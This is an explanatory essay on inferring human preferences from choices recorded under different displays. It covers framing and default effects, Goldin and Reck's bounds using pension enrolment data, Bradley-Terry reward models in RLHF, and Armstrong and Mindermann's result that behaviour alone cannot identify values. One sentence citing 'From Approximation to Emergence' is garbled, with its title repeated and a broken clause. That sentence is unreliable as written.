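# Inferring Human Preferences from Choices Recorded under Different Displays

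## Recorded choices, displays and values

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they choose. Economists infer preferences from purchases, online platforms from clicks, and AI developers from the judgments of people paid to compare a model's answers. This becomes difficult when people's choices depend on how the options are displayed.

A customer opens an account with an internet company, and a form asks whether the company may use her data to target advertising. She leaves the permission box as she finds it, so her data stay private if the box starts empty, and the company gets them if it starts ticked. Both versions of the form offer the same two options, and she is free to choose either. It is unclear which choice, if either, shows what she values, because an empty box is as much a default as a ticked one, and she may have given the matter no thought in either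 case.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give illustrative numbers for this case. If 40% of customers give permission when they have to opt in and 65% do when they have to opt out, a company that sees only the first figure will conclude that most of its customers want privacy, and a company that sees only the second will conclude the opposite. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, report wider gaps at four real companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. After six months in the job, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined if they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% if the company enrolled them unless they objected. These figures come from changes of company policy rather than a randomised trial, but a shift in hiring is unlikely to have moved enrolment by 50 points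 or more.

### Terms

A recorded choice is a logged selection, click, purchase, rating or comparison, together with the display under which the person made it. The display, which economists call a frame, is how the options appear, including their order, the default, the wording, the layout and any added information. When the display changes, the options and the person's reason for wanting one of them must stay the same. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season is not a frame, because it changes what she wants. Added information is harder to classify because it can change how a page looks and also give the reader a good reason to choose differently.

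An observer infers a revealed preference from what someone chooses and a stated preference from what she says she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that her statement can be treated as one more piece of behaviour or as a report from the only person with direct access to her own mind. Either way, the question she answers also has a display, which includes its wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic demonstration that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

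Reflective endorsement means that a person still approves of a choice or outcome after learning more about it and thinking it over. Philosophers also use a more demanding idea, the preferences someone would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant facts and no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is no easy way to determine what those preferences would be. The customer with the tick box might provide three conflicting pieces of evidence about her preferences: she shares her data by default, says in a survey that she prefers privacy, and then decides that she does not mind sharing once she has read what the company does with the data.

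### The weak axiom, and how displays break it

The classical theory of revealed preference began as an attempt to avoid most of these distinctions. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and with them any appeal to states of mind. Economists have mostly not gone that far, but they kept his method. They observe choices, derive a ranking from them, and check that the choices are consistent enough for a ranking to exist.

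The check is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a person who chooses X when Y is available never chooses Y over X from any set of options that contains both. If her choices violate the axiom, the method yields contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* gives the example of a shopper who buys one bundle of goods at one set of prices and another bundle at another, although she could have afforded both each time. The method then implies that she strictly prefers each bundle to the other, which is impossible on any ordinary meaning of "prefer".

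The customer with the tick box does the same thing. Her options were "share" and "keep private" on both forms, and the axiom depends only on the set of options, not on the tick. Goldin and Reck give a short proof that covers whole groups. Suppose that customers are randomly assigned a form, and that the form does not affect their preferences. If every choice matched the chooser's preference, each customer would answer the same way on either form, and the two groups would give permission at the same rate. With rates of 40% and 65%, at least a quarter of the customers must give an answer that depends on the form. For each of them, at least one of the two answers does not match their preference.

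Redescribing the options can save the axiom, and sometimes the new description is right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the bowl but takes it when there is also an orange. Taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two. It is harder to believe that sharing data through a ticked box is a different outcome from sharing it through an empty one. Redescription also has a drawback, because if every display creates new options, a choice under one display carries no information about choices under any other.

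The alternative is to drop the assumption that every choice reveals a preference. Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests, and they list passive choice first among the signs that the two may differ. People stay with a default because they keep putting off the switch, or because they mistake the default for advice. Goldin and Reck relax the assumption less. They still treat choices as preferences, but only for consistent choosers, who would pick the same option under every display being compared. What an analyst can learn about everyone else depends on further conditions.

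### Scores from comparisons

People also answer differently when the display stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a chatbot's polite reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Under the weak axiom, such answers are inconsistent and nothing more can be learned from them, whereas statisticians include chance in their models from the start.

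Their standard tool for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered independently in 1952. Each option has a score s, and the probability that someone chooses A over B is a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

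P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

If two options have equal scores, the model predicts that people choose each one 50% of the time. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people choose the higher-scored option 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88%. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The model also assumes that odds multiply. If people choose A over B at two to one and B over C at three to one, it predicts that they choose A over C at six to one. It therefore can't fit a group that usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

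This model is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's choices between two answers to the same prompt and use these to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

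The most common reward model is Bradley-Terry with a neural network supplying the scores. For each comparison the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned to the answer the person chose. Training therefore pushes up the score of the chosen answer and pushes down the score of the other, hardest where the model had them in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* being its short title, 

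advises developers to judge such a model by how well it predicts comparisons it has not seen, and not to read its raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

The penalty depends on the prompt and the two answers, but has no term for which answer came first or how the question was worded on the page. Lambert says the effect of small changes in the rating interface is not well studied. The wording of prompts, at least, seems to affect ratings. In a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues took prompts that they judged to mean the same thing and compared the scores that the same annotator had given them. In 16.7% of cases, the scores differed by more than 30 points. The figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, and some annotators may have seen a real difference in meaning where the researchers saw none.

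### A worked example

Suppose that people choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time when A comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. Plain Bradley-Terry cannot fit both rates, since it allows one probability per pair. The usual repair is an extra term for order. Chess statisticians need the same term because White moves first, and Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, credits it to Davidson and Beaver in 1977. Write d for the score difference between A and B, and o for the order effect, which helps A when it comes first and hurts it equally when it comes second:

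A first: d + o = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.847

A second: d − o = ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.201

Half the sum of the two lines gives d, about 0.32, and half the difference gives o, about 0.52. The majority choice changes with the order because the order effect is larger than the score difference. Setting o to zero gives a prediction of 58% under a neutral display. This is a counterfactual choice prediction, a model's estimate of what people would choose under a display they did not see.

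The 58% figure depends on the assumption that the order effect is symmetric, which cannot be tested with these data. The model has two unknowns and two observed rates, so it fits perfectly whether or not the assumption is true. If coming first helped A by 0.80 and coming second hurt it by only 0.25, the model would reproduce the 70% and the 45% equally well, but the neutral figure would be 51%. The shape of the curve matters much less. Replacing the logistic curve with the normal curve of the related Thurstone-Mosteller model still gives 58%, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit similarly.

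Glickman objects instead that the order effect may vary from pair to pair. He suspected that stronger chess players benefit more from moving first and built a model that allows for this, although the 11,802 decisive games he examined showed only a faint hint of it. With written answers, order might matter more when both are long and the rater is tired.

It is also unclear what a neutral display would look like, since two answers side by side still have a left and a right. Shuffling the order produces an average of 57.5%, close to the prediction, but each person in that average saw one order or the other. A reward model trained on the shuffled comparisons would learn a score difference of about 0.30. If A had always come first, it would learn 0.85, and adding raters would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Even without an order effect, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning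 For Economics* (2026) argues, pooling people who disagree does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score depends on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the model.

### From a prediction to a value

Suppose someone builds the neutral display and 58% of people choose A, as predicted. That result would not by itself show that 58% of people prefer A. Goldin and Reck see little reason to believe that, where defaults or order sway people, any recorded display leads everyone to the option they prefer. Even when order has no effect, people may choose in haste or misunderstand the options.

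A defender can reply that the percentage is itself a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, that can be a real, weak preference, and training on it can be defensible. But they worry that similar percentages also come from people who have no preference, and from reactions to wording and order that a model should not learn, and the percentage alone does not distinguish these cases.

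Even a real preference may not be something the person values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and whose behaviour a model could predict well without identifying what this person values. Treating the smoking as a lapse and the wish as the value, or the other way round, requires a normative assumption about which choices count as mistakes and which express values, and choice data alone cannot supply that assumption.

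The inference from a log to a value thus runs along a chain:

recorded choice → prediction under another display → preference → value

Predicting choices under a new display from recorded choices is a statistical step, and anyone who can show people the new display can check the prediction. Inferring a preference from the prediction requires grounds for thinking that people choose what they want under that display. Inferring a value from the preference requires a judgment about which preferences a person would stand by, and reflective endorsement is probably the closest thing to evidence for that judgment. Nobody can measure values directly, so the predicted choice, which can be measured, often serves as a proxy for them.

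Social networks predict people's choices from their past behaviour to pick the stories and advertisements in their feeds. AI developers use reward models, which predict raters' choices, to decide which answers a language model should learn to give. Researchers simulate publics by using models to estimate how a population would answer a question it has not been asked. Predicting clicks is enough for a platform that only wants clicks, but a claim that its feed shows people what they value depends on the whole chain of inference from recorded choices to values. So does a developer's claim that training on raters' comparisons has aligned a model with human values.

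## What choices under two displays reveal about preferences

Economists have worked out what an analyst can learn about preferences by comparing choices recorded under two displays, and which assumptions the comparison requires. An analyst cannot tell how much a display influenced choices if they were all recorded under that display.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, write c(A, f) for the option that a person picks from a set of options A under a frame f. Standard models of choice include only A. Salant and Rubinstein count even a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue as a frame if it affects which holiday people choose.

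One of their examples shows how much an analyst can lose by recording the choice without the frame. Suppose a shopper gives each product a fixed weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product, and buys the product with the highest total. Enough advertising can lead her to buy any product. An analyst who pools her purchases without the advertisement counts will find that she buys each product at some point, and will learn nothing about the weights. With the counts, the analyst could begin to infer the weights.

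### Choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking options only where a person's choices agree. Under their rule, x ranks above y (written x P* y) if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the display. If a customer lets the company use her data whether the box on the form starts ticked or empty, the rule ranks sharing above privacy for her. If she shares only when the box starts ticked, the rule ranks neither option above the other.

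If the evidence covers every finite set of options, the rule never produces a cycle in which x ranks above y, y above z and z above x, however erratic the choices are. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that never contradicts a choice ranks fewer pairs of options. Bernheim defends the approach in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) by arguing that it defines welfare by choice itself, and so needs no unverifiable assumptions about the objectives behind the choice.

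The analyst must still decide what belongs to the option and what belongs to the display. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision on the person's behalf. A planner who has to give someone a red or green car can ask which one she would choose, because the colour means the same whoever chooses. But the moment at which she chooses describes her act of choosing, which disappears once the planner takes over, so Bernheim and Rangel treat it as part of the display.

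Where choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel advise analysts to "live with whatever ambiguity remains". An analyst can reduce the ambiguity by excluding some choices, such as those people made while confused or manipulated, but Bernheim and Rangel want the analyst to state the reasons. In one of their examples, someone picks one option in advance and the other when the moment arrives. Some would trust the earlier choice because temptation had not yet set in, and others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only at the time. Excluding either choice requires a normative assumption.

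The rule can also fail to rank two options when a log of displays would have shown which one a person prefers. In another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person has one ranking for what catches her attention and another for what she prefers. She considers only the first few options that catch her attention and picks the one she likes best. If she notices b before a but prefers a, she chooses b when she has time to consider one option and a when she has time to consider two. These choices conflict, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. An analyst who knew how many options she had considered could tell that she prefers a, because she chose it after considering both.

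Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, discusses two American states that had to choose a default for car insurance in the 1990s. New Jersey made the cheaper policy, with a limited right to sue, the default, and Pennsylvania made the full policy the default. The choice of default doesn't affect drivers who would buy the same policy in either state. It affects those who go along with the default. Because their choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not reveal which policy they prefer, which is information that would help a state choose the default.

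The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because an analyst needs to know what the same person chooses under each display, and most logs record each person's choices under only one.

### Four assumptions

Goldin and Reck work with logs of that kind, for two options and two displays. In the privacy example, D = 0 stands for the opt-in form and D = 1 for the opt-out form. Customer i would answer Yᵢ(0) on the opt-in form and Yᵢ(1) on the opt-out form, where 1 means sharing her data and 0 means keeping them private. Her preference, Y*ᵢ, is also 1 or 0. The company observes the form she received and her answer to it, but not her preference or the answer she would have given on the other form.

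A consistent chooser gives the same answer under both displays, so Cᵢ = 1 − |Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)| equals 1. Everyone else is display-sensitive and has Cᵢ = 0. The analysis depends on four assumptions.

| Assumption | In symbols | In the privacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | Y*ᵢ does not depend on D | The form does not change whether a customer wants to share her data |
| Frame exogeneity | (Yᵢ(0), Yᵢ(1)) ⊥ Dᵢ | Which form a customer receives is unrelated to how she would answer either one |
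| Consistency principle | Cᵢ = 1 ⇒ Yᵢ = Y*ᵢ | A customer who would give the same answer on both forms prefers that answer |
| Frame monotonicity | Yᵢ(1) ≥ Yᵢ(0) for every i | Nobody shares on the opt-in form but refuses on the opt-out form |

Assigning forms at random guarantees exogeneity. Monotonicity is the assumption that making an option the default may lead some people to choose it, but never leads anyone to reject it.

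### Counting the consistent choosers

A customer who shares her data on the opt-in form has gone against the default, so by monotonicity she would also have shared on the opt-out form. She is therefore a consistent chooser, and by the consistency principle she prefers sharing. Conversely, every consistent chooser who prefers sharing will share on the opt-in form. The opt-in rate, Y(0), is therefore the proportion of all customers who are consistent and prefer sharing. In the example it is 40%.

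The customers who refuse on the opt-out form have gone against the default in the other direction. They make up 1 − Y(1), or 35%, and they are the consistent choosers who prefer privacy. The two percentages come from different people, but exogeneity makes each group representative of all customers, so the analyst can add them. Consistent choosers are 75% of the total, and the proportion of them who prefer sharing is

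Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 0.53

The other 25% of customers go along with whichever form they get. The company can measure the size of this group but can't identify all its members, because someone who keeps her data private on the opt-in form may care about privacy or may have just accepted the default.

The same arithmetic applies to the two chatbot answers in the earlier worked example, where people chose A 70% of the time when it came first and 45% when it came second. If each person would give a fixed answer in each order, 75% are consistent and 60% of those prefer A. The Bradley-Terry model with an order term gave 58%. The figures are close, but 58% is the predicted share of all people who would choose A under a neutral display, while 60% is the share who prefer A among only the consistent three-quarters.

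Monotonicity fails if some customers resist defaults, for example by refusing anything a company has ticked for them and asking for it when the box is empty. Goldin and Reck call them frame-defiers. On either form a defier goes against the default, so the calculation mistakes her for a consistent chooser, one who prefers sharing if she got the opt-in form and one who prefers privacy if she got the other. If defiers are a proportion α of all customers, they inflate both the 40% and the 35% by α, and the correct figure for the consistent choosers is

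(Y(0) − α) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1) − 2α)

The estimated share of consistent choosers who prefer sharing is 53% with no defiers, 54% with 5% defiers, and 100% with 35% defiers, the most that the data allow. Ignoring defiers always moves the estimate towards one half, so an analyst who doubts monotonicity can still conclude that this share is at least 53%.

### From consistent choosers to everyone

Under all four assumptions, the display-sensitive customers make up Y(1) − Y(0) of the total, and their choices do not show what they prefer. The proportion of all customers who prefer sharing is Y(0) if none of the display-sensitive customers prefer it, and Y(1) if all of them do. The true proportion therefore lies between the two observed rates, here 40% and 65%. This range is narrow when the display changes few people's choices.

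Without monotonicity, the range becomes

max{Y(0) − (1 − Y(1)), 0} ≤ proportion who prefer sharing ≤ min{Y(0) + Y(1), 1}

which in the example runs from 5% to 100%. It can even include values outside both observed rates, so that most people may prefer an option that only a minority chooses under either display.

Salant and Rubinstein's model of choice from a list shows how this could happen. A person reads down the list and takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one if nothing is. Suppose people choose between answers A and B this way. For 45% of them both answers are good enough, for 40% neither is, and for 15% only B is. When A comes first, the 45% take it and everyone else takes B. When A comes second, the 40% take it because it is last, and everyone else takes B. A therefore loses in both orders, with 45% and then 40%. Yet the 85% who find both answers good enough, or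 neither, might all like A slightly better. If so, each order leads a different group to choose B over the answer they prefer, and this can't be seen from either result. Under monotonicity this cannot happen, because a display then shifts everyone it affects toward the same answer.

To get from a range to a single number, an analyst has to know how preference and consistency are related:

proportion of everyone who prefers sharing = proportion of consistent choosers who do − cov(Y*, C) / E[C]

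Here E[C] is the proportion of consistent choosers, and the covariance is positive if people who prefer sharing are more often consistent. If preference and consistency are unrelated, the consistent choosers represent everyone and the answer is 53%. Goldin and Reck expect them to be related in many applications and describe two reasons.

In one model, people differ in general traits such as education. If well-educated customers are both more consistent and more protective of their data, the consistent choosers are a biased sample, but the analyst can correct the bias by comparing people with the same education. In the other model, people change a default only when the gain is worth the effort. A customer who dreads being tracked will untick the box, while one who mildly likes personalised advertisements will not bother to tick it. Two customers who look identical in the company's records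 may then differ in consistency because their preferences differ, and matching them on education or age does not remove the bias.

A further approach is to make some people more consistent and see which option they turn out to prefer. Goldin and Reck call the tool a decision quality instrument. It is a change in circumstances, such as more time or a simpler form, that affects how easily a display sways people without affecting what they want. Researchers could also work in the opposite direction and have some people memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. With hypothetical figures for the privacy example, the calculation looks like this:

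| Circumstances | Share data, opt-in | Share data, opt-out | Consistent choosers | Of those, prefer sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 65% | 75% | 53% |
| Easier decision | 45% | 50% | 95% | 47% |

The easier decision turns another 20% of customers into consistent choosers. Consistent choosers who prefer sharing rise from 40% to 45% of all customers, so those who prefer sharing account for 5 of the 20 points:

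0.05 / 0.20 = 25%

The easier decision reveals the preferences of some people whom the default had swayed, and only a quarter of these people want to share their data. The range for the percentage of all customers who want to share narrows from 40–65% to 45–50%. At most half of all customers therefore prefer sharing, even though most of the original consistent choosers did.

The result also assumes that making the decision easier doesn't make anyone less consistent or change anyone's preferences. Extra time could change customers' preferences if they used it to read what the company does with their data. Goldin and Reck suggest checking for this by making the same change in a setting where the display has no effect. Choices there should stay the same if the change leaves preferences alone.

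### A pension plan before and after 1998

Goldin and Reck apply the method to the records of a large American health care and insurance firm, which Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied in 2001. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up for the firm's retirement savings plan. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically at 3% of salary unless they opted out. Under both rules, the firm added 50 cents to every dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of salary, and employees could keep the firm's contribution only if they stayed for two years.

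Under opt-in, 49.1% of employees enrolled, and under opt-out, 85.9% did. The consistent choosers are thus the 49.1% who enrolled under opt-in plus the 14.1% who declined under opt-out, or 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of them prefer enrolment. If the firm had assigned the two rules at random in equal numbers and pooled the results, the enrolment rate would have been 67.5%, because an even mix of defaults enrols half of the display-sensitive employees. Goldin and Reck describe the same problem in a referendum with two randomly assigned wordings. The mixture pulls the vote towards 50%, which could defeat a proposal that needs a supermajority.

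How many of all the firm's employees prefer enrolment depends on what the analyst is willing to assume.

| Assumptions | Employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|
| Separability, exogeneity and the consistency principle | 35.0–100% |
| All four, including monotonicity | 49.1–85.9% |
| All four, and consistent choosers prefer enrolment at least as often as the others | 49.1–77.7% |
| All four, and consistent choosers have the same preferences as the others | 77.7% |
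| All four, and the two groups have the same preferences among employees of equal pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| All four, and employees follow the default when too little is at stake for them | 69.2% |

The data suggest that 77.7% overstates the share of all employees who prefer enrolment. Goldin and Reck split the employees by pay, age, sex and race and found that groups with more consistent choosers also had more people who preferred enrolment. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and the consistent choosers in the higher-paid group were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment than those in the lower-paid group. The low-paid, whom the default swayed most, seem to want the plan less. Only an opposite pattern within every group would cancel this out, and Goldin and Reck consider that a remote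 possibility.

The 75.0% and 69.2% estimates both account for these group differences, but they rest on different assumptions about why two employees with the same pay, age, sex and race might respond differently to the default. If the reason is unrelated to the plan, such as a general habit of leaving forms alone, 70.9% of the display-sensitive employees prefer enrolment. If the reason is that some of them have less to gain or lose, only 56.1% do. The enrolment records don't show which assumption is correct. The standard errors on the population estimates are 0.8 and 3.5 points. Data from a larger firm would have reduced these errors, but the two estimates would still differ.

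A majority favours enrolment in all three single estimates, and under the four basic assumptions alone the proportion is at least 49.1%. That result is fairly firm, given that more than a third of people went with whatever default the form set. It is much harder to say whether the exact figure is nearer 70% or 78%.

### How the assumptions could fail

The method requires that the default does not change what employees want. An employee who knows little about pensions might take automatic enrolment as her employer's advice, so the display itself would give her a reason to join. Goldin and Reck reply that employees whom the firm had not enrolled automatically did not move their savings rates towards 3% once that became the default for newcomers. They add that a firm that matches contributions pays more when more people join, so employees have reason to doubt that its default is disinterested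 advice. The first reply is weaker than it looks, because established employees had already made up their minds, while a new recruit with many forms to complete is more likely to want guidance.

Exogeneity is easier to defend here, although the firm did not randomise. Employees hired shortly before and after the change had similar pay, age, sex and race. An unrecorded difference, such as in attitudes to saving, could still have biased the comparison, but only if it appeared at the same time as the new rule.

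The consistency principle is the most vulnerable, because comparing choices under two displays can't reveal a bias that operates under both. Goldin and Reck describe people who choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, one of which is the default. Some accept the default. Others decide for themselves but give too much weight to the present, and take the smaller sum whichever option is the default. The method counts them as consistent choosers who prefer the smaller sum, although some of them would be better off waiting by their own long-run standards.

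Impatience causes this error when employees turn the plan down under both rules because they overvalue today's pay. If an impatient employee instead puts off the paperwork for months but then chooses the plan that suits her, her delay makes her display-sensitive, and the method handles her correctly.

The estimates imply that most employees at the firm who were under 30 and earned less than $20,000 preferred not to enrol. They may have been impatient, or expected to leave before the two years were up and lose the firm's contribution. Goldin and Reck found that the estimated preferences of each group were closely related to the proportion of its members who were still at the firm after two years, with an R² above 90%. This fits the second explanation but does not exclude the first, since people who change jobs often may also save little.

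If such a bias is present, the calculation still estimates what people would choose without the effect of the default. Goldin and Reck accept that this counterfactual choice then needs further correction before it becomes a preference. A researcher who suspects impatience could also record choices in which both payments lie in the future. The otherwise hidden bias would then be visible in the data as a second display effect.

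Monotonicity can be partly tested. If enrolment had fallen under the opt-out rule in any group of employees, that group must have contained defiers, but enrolment rose in every group. A few defiers could still have gone unnoticed among the larger number who followed the default. Defiers seem unlikely with pensions, because they would have to fill in a form to reject whichever default applied. Monotonicity is harder to accept when the displays differ in the order of two options, because someone who reads down the list and settles for the last option is a defier whenever most others favour the first.

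People who answer at random cause a similar problem. If 20% of the raters comparing the two chatbot answers toss a coin, half of them will choose against the display in either order and look like consistent choosers. They account for 10 of the 45 percentage points for A when it comes second, and for 10 of the 30 points for B when A comes first. Without them, 35 of the remaining 55 points favour A, or 64% instead of 60%. An analyst cannot tell how many raters toss a coin from one answer each, and would have to ask some of them the same question twice.

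### When the analyst knows how displays distort choice

Goldin and Reck try to stay neutral about the psychology behind a display effect. *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) examines whether an analyst with an exact theory of how people choose can work backwards from choices to preferences. The analyst knows how each display turns a person's true ranking into choices, and can observe the same person choosing from many sets of options under many displays. Even with this information, whether the analyst can infer the person's preferences depends on the theory.

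In the first case, a person accepts either of her two favourite options and takes whichever she sees first. Her true ranking is c, a, b, d. If the options appear in alphabetical order, she takes a whenever it is available, exactly as someone with the ranking a, c, b, d would. If c appears before a, she takes c instead, and so would someone with the other ranking. Because her choice between a and c depends only on their order, more displays cannot reveal which she prefers, and the analyst cannot tell which order would serve her best.

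The second case is a shopper who uses a search engine that spreads four products over two pages. She looks at the second page only if nothing on the first is in stock, and she always picks her favorite available product on the page she is viewing. Her true ranking is again c, a, b, d. When the first page shows a and b, her choices reveal that she prefers a to b and c to d, which leaves six possible rankings. When the first page shows a and d, her choices reveal that she prefers a to d and c to b. Only four rankings fit the choices under both displays, and all of them have a and c as the top two. The analyst now knows that a and c belong on the first page, but not which of them she prefers.

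The two people make similar mistakes, and both sometimes miss their favourite because something else came first. The shopper compares the products on a page, however, and the comparisons leave evidence of her preferences in her choices. Benkert and Netzer prove that, for a given true ranking, enough data will eventually identify the best display if and only if enough data would eventually identify the ranking itself. They also describe a class of theories in which choices never rule out any display as inferior. These theories have what Benkert and Netzer call the frame-cancellation property:

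d(d(≽, f₁), f₂) = d(≽, f₂)

Here ≽ is the true ranking and d(≽, f) is the ranking that choices imply under display f. Suppose the analyst treats the ranking implied by the first display as the true one, uses it to predict what the person would choose under the second, and the prediction matches her actual choices. The analyst can then never rule out that the first display showed her real preferences, and the same holds for every other display. A person who always accepts the default when there are two options fits this description, and the enrolment data are consistent with the firm's display-sensitive employees fitting it too.

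Collecting the data may be impractical even when they can identify a ranking. The shopper's case takes two or three displays, but in the worst case the number of displays rises with the number of possible rankings, which is 24 for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten.

Goldin and Reck estimate what display-sensitive employees prefer by using information about other people. They assume either that these employees resemble consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race, or that a particular model of effort and reward describes them. Benkert and Netzer accept that, if such assumptions hold, an analyst can find the display that leads most people to the option they prefer. Because the assumptions concern the population, the analyst still cannot tell from them what any one display-sensitive employee wants.

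### How much people care

All these results concern which of two options people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. A default that slightly benefits 60% of people and badly harms the other 40% may be a poor one. Goldin and Reck show how price changes could help measure strength of preference. An analyst who sees choices under both displays at many prices can repeat the same calculation at each price to get a demand curve without the display effect. To compare the two displays in money, Goldin and Reck must also assume that people who would pay more than others for an option under one display would also pay more under the other, and truly value the option more.

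In *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022) report experiments with fuel economy labels for cars and health labels for sugary drinks. Buyers who saw the labels bought fewer cars with poor fuel economy and fewer sugary drinks, as intended. The researchers conclude that the labels may still have made people worse off, because welfare depends on how much buyers' mistakes vary, as well as on their average size. For example, a health label could put off people who already drink little soda and have no effect on those who drink too much, so average consumption would fall without correcting the largest mistakes.

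## Why a perfect prediction of choices can leave values open

The pension firm's records do not show why some employees accept the default. An analyst with a model that correctly predicted what every employee would choose under every possible display would have solved counterfactual choice prediction, but would still not know what the employees want.

If an employee joins the plan when the firm enrols her automatically but stays out when she has to sign up, at least three explanations fit her choices.

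| What she wants | How she decides | Firm enrols her | She must sign up | Default that suits her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pension | Leaves forms as she finds them | In the plan | Out of the plan | Automatic enrolment |
| Her full pay now | Leaves forms as she finds them | In the plan | Out of the plan | Sign-up |
| To do whatever the firm treats as normal | Works out what she wants and does it | In the plan | Out of the plan | Either |

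On the last account, she values following the default, so she is neither passive nor mistaken. The comparison of two displays relied on the assumption that the default doesn't change what people want, which is false on this account. The accounts predict the same choices but lead to different advice for the firm about which default to set.

Trying another display would not settle what the employee wants. Suppose the model predicts that she would join if she had to complete a form with no default. If people express their wishes when a form makes them answer, this is evidence that she wants to join. But an employee who would rather have the pay might also tick "join" because she guesses that her employer hopes for it. The model already predicts her choice on every form, so no further choice could show the analyst which forms bring out her wishes.

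*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict behaviour from assumptions about beliefs and goals, from inverse models, which infer beliefs and goals from behaviour. Predicting behaviour well does not guarantee inferring beliefs and goals correctly. The paper describes a study of choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, in which an unconstrained neural network predicted people's decisions better than any existing psychological theory. A model that mixed several classic theories then predicted the decisions equally well. An engineer who needs only predictions can use either model, even though the two describe the decisions quite differently.

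### Splitting behaviour into wants and decisions

Benkert and Netzer gave their analyst an exact theory of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, take the theory away and give the analyst perfect knowledge of behaviour instead. They describe a person by two unknowns. Her reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, according to how much she wants it. Her planner p is her way of deciding, with all its skill, haste and bias, and it turns a reward function into behaviour. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation. The analyst knows π and looks for a pair that satisfies

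p(R) = π

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the person's policy π, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. Knowing perfectly what someone does therefore rules out no hypothesis about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

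This error could lead a machine that acts on the person's behalf to serve her badly. Whatever the machine does, some reward function fits her behaviour and makes the machine's loss at least half the largest possible.

So far this may look like a trick, since the proof allows absurd planners. Scientists always have more hypotheses than their data can exclude, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not help here. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something, and they find that some of the simplest accounts of a person are absurd:

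| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst |

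A program that contains a fitting pair can produce π with one short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. A program that contains π can produce any pair in the table with a few extra lines, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever π does. The pairs in the table are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

A sensible account of someone's choices also has an opposite that predicts the same choices. The opposite account reverses the sign of every reward, and its planner reverses the sign back before deciding. For example, someone who wants a pension and is fairly good at getting what she wants behaves exactly like someone who dreads a pension and is fairly good at getting what she dreads. The second description is longer only by the instruction to reverse the signs.

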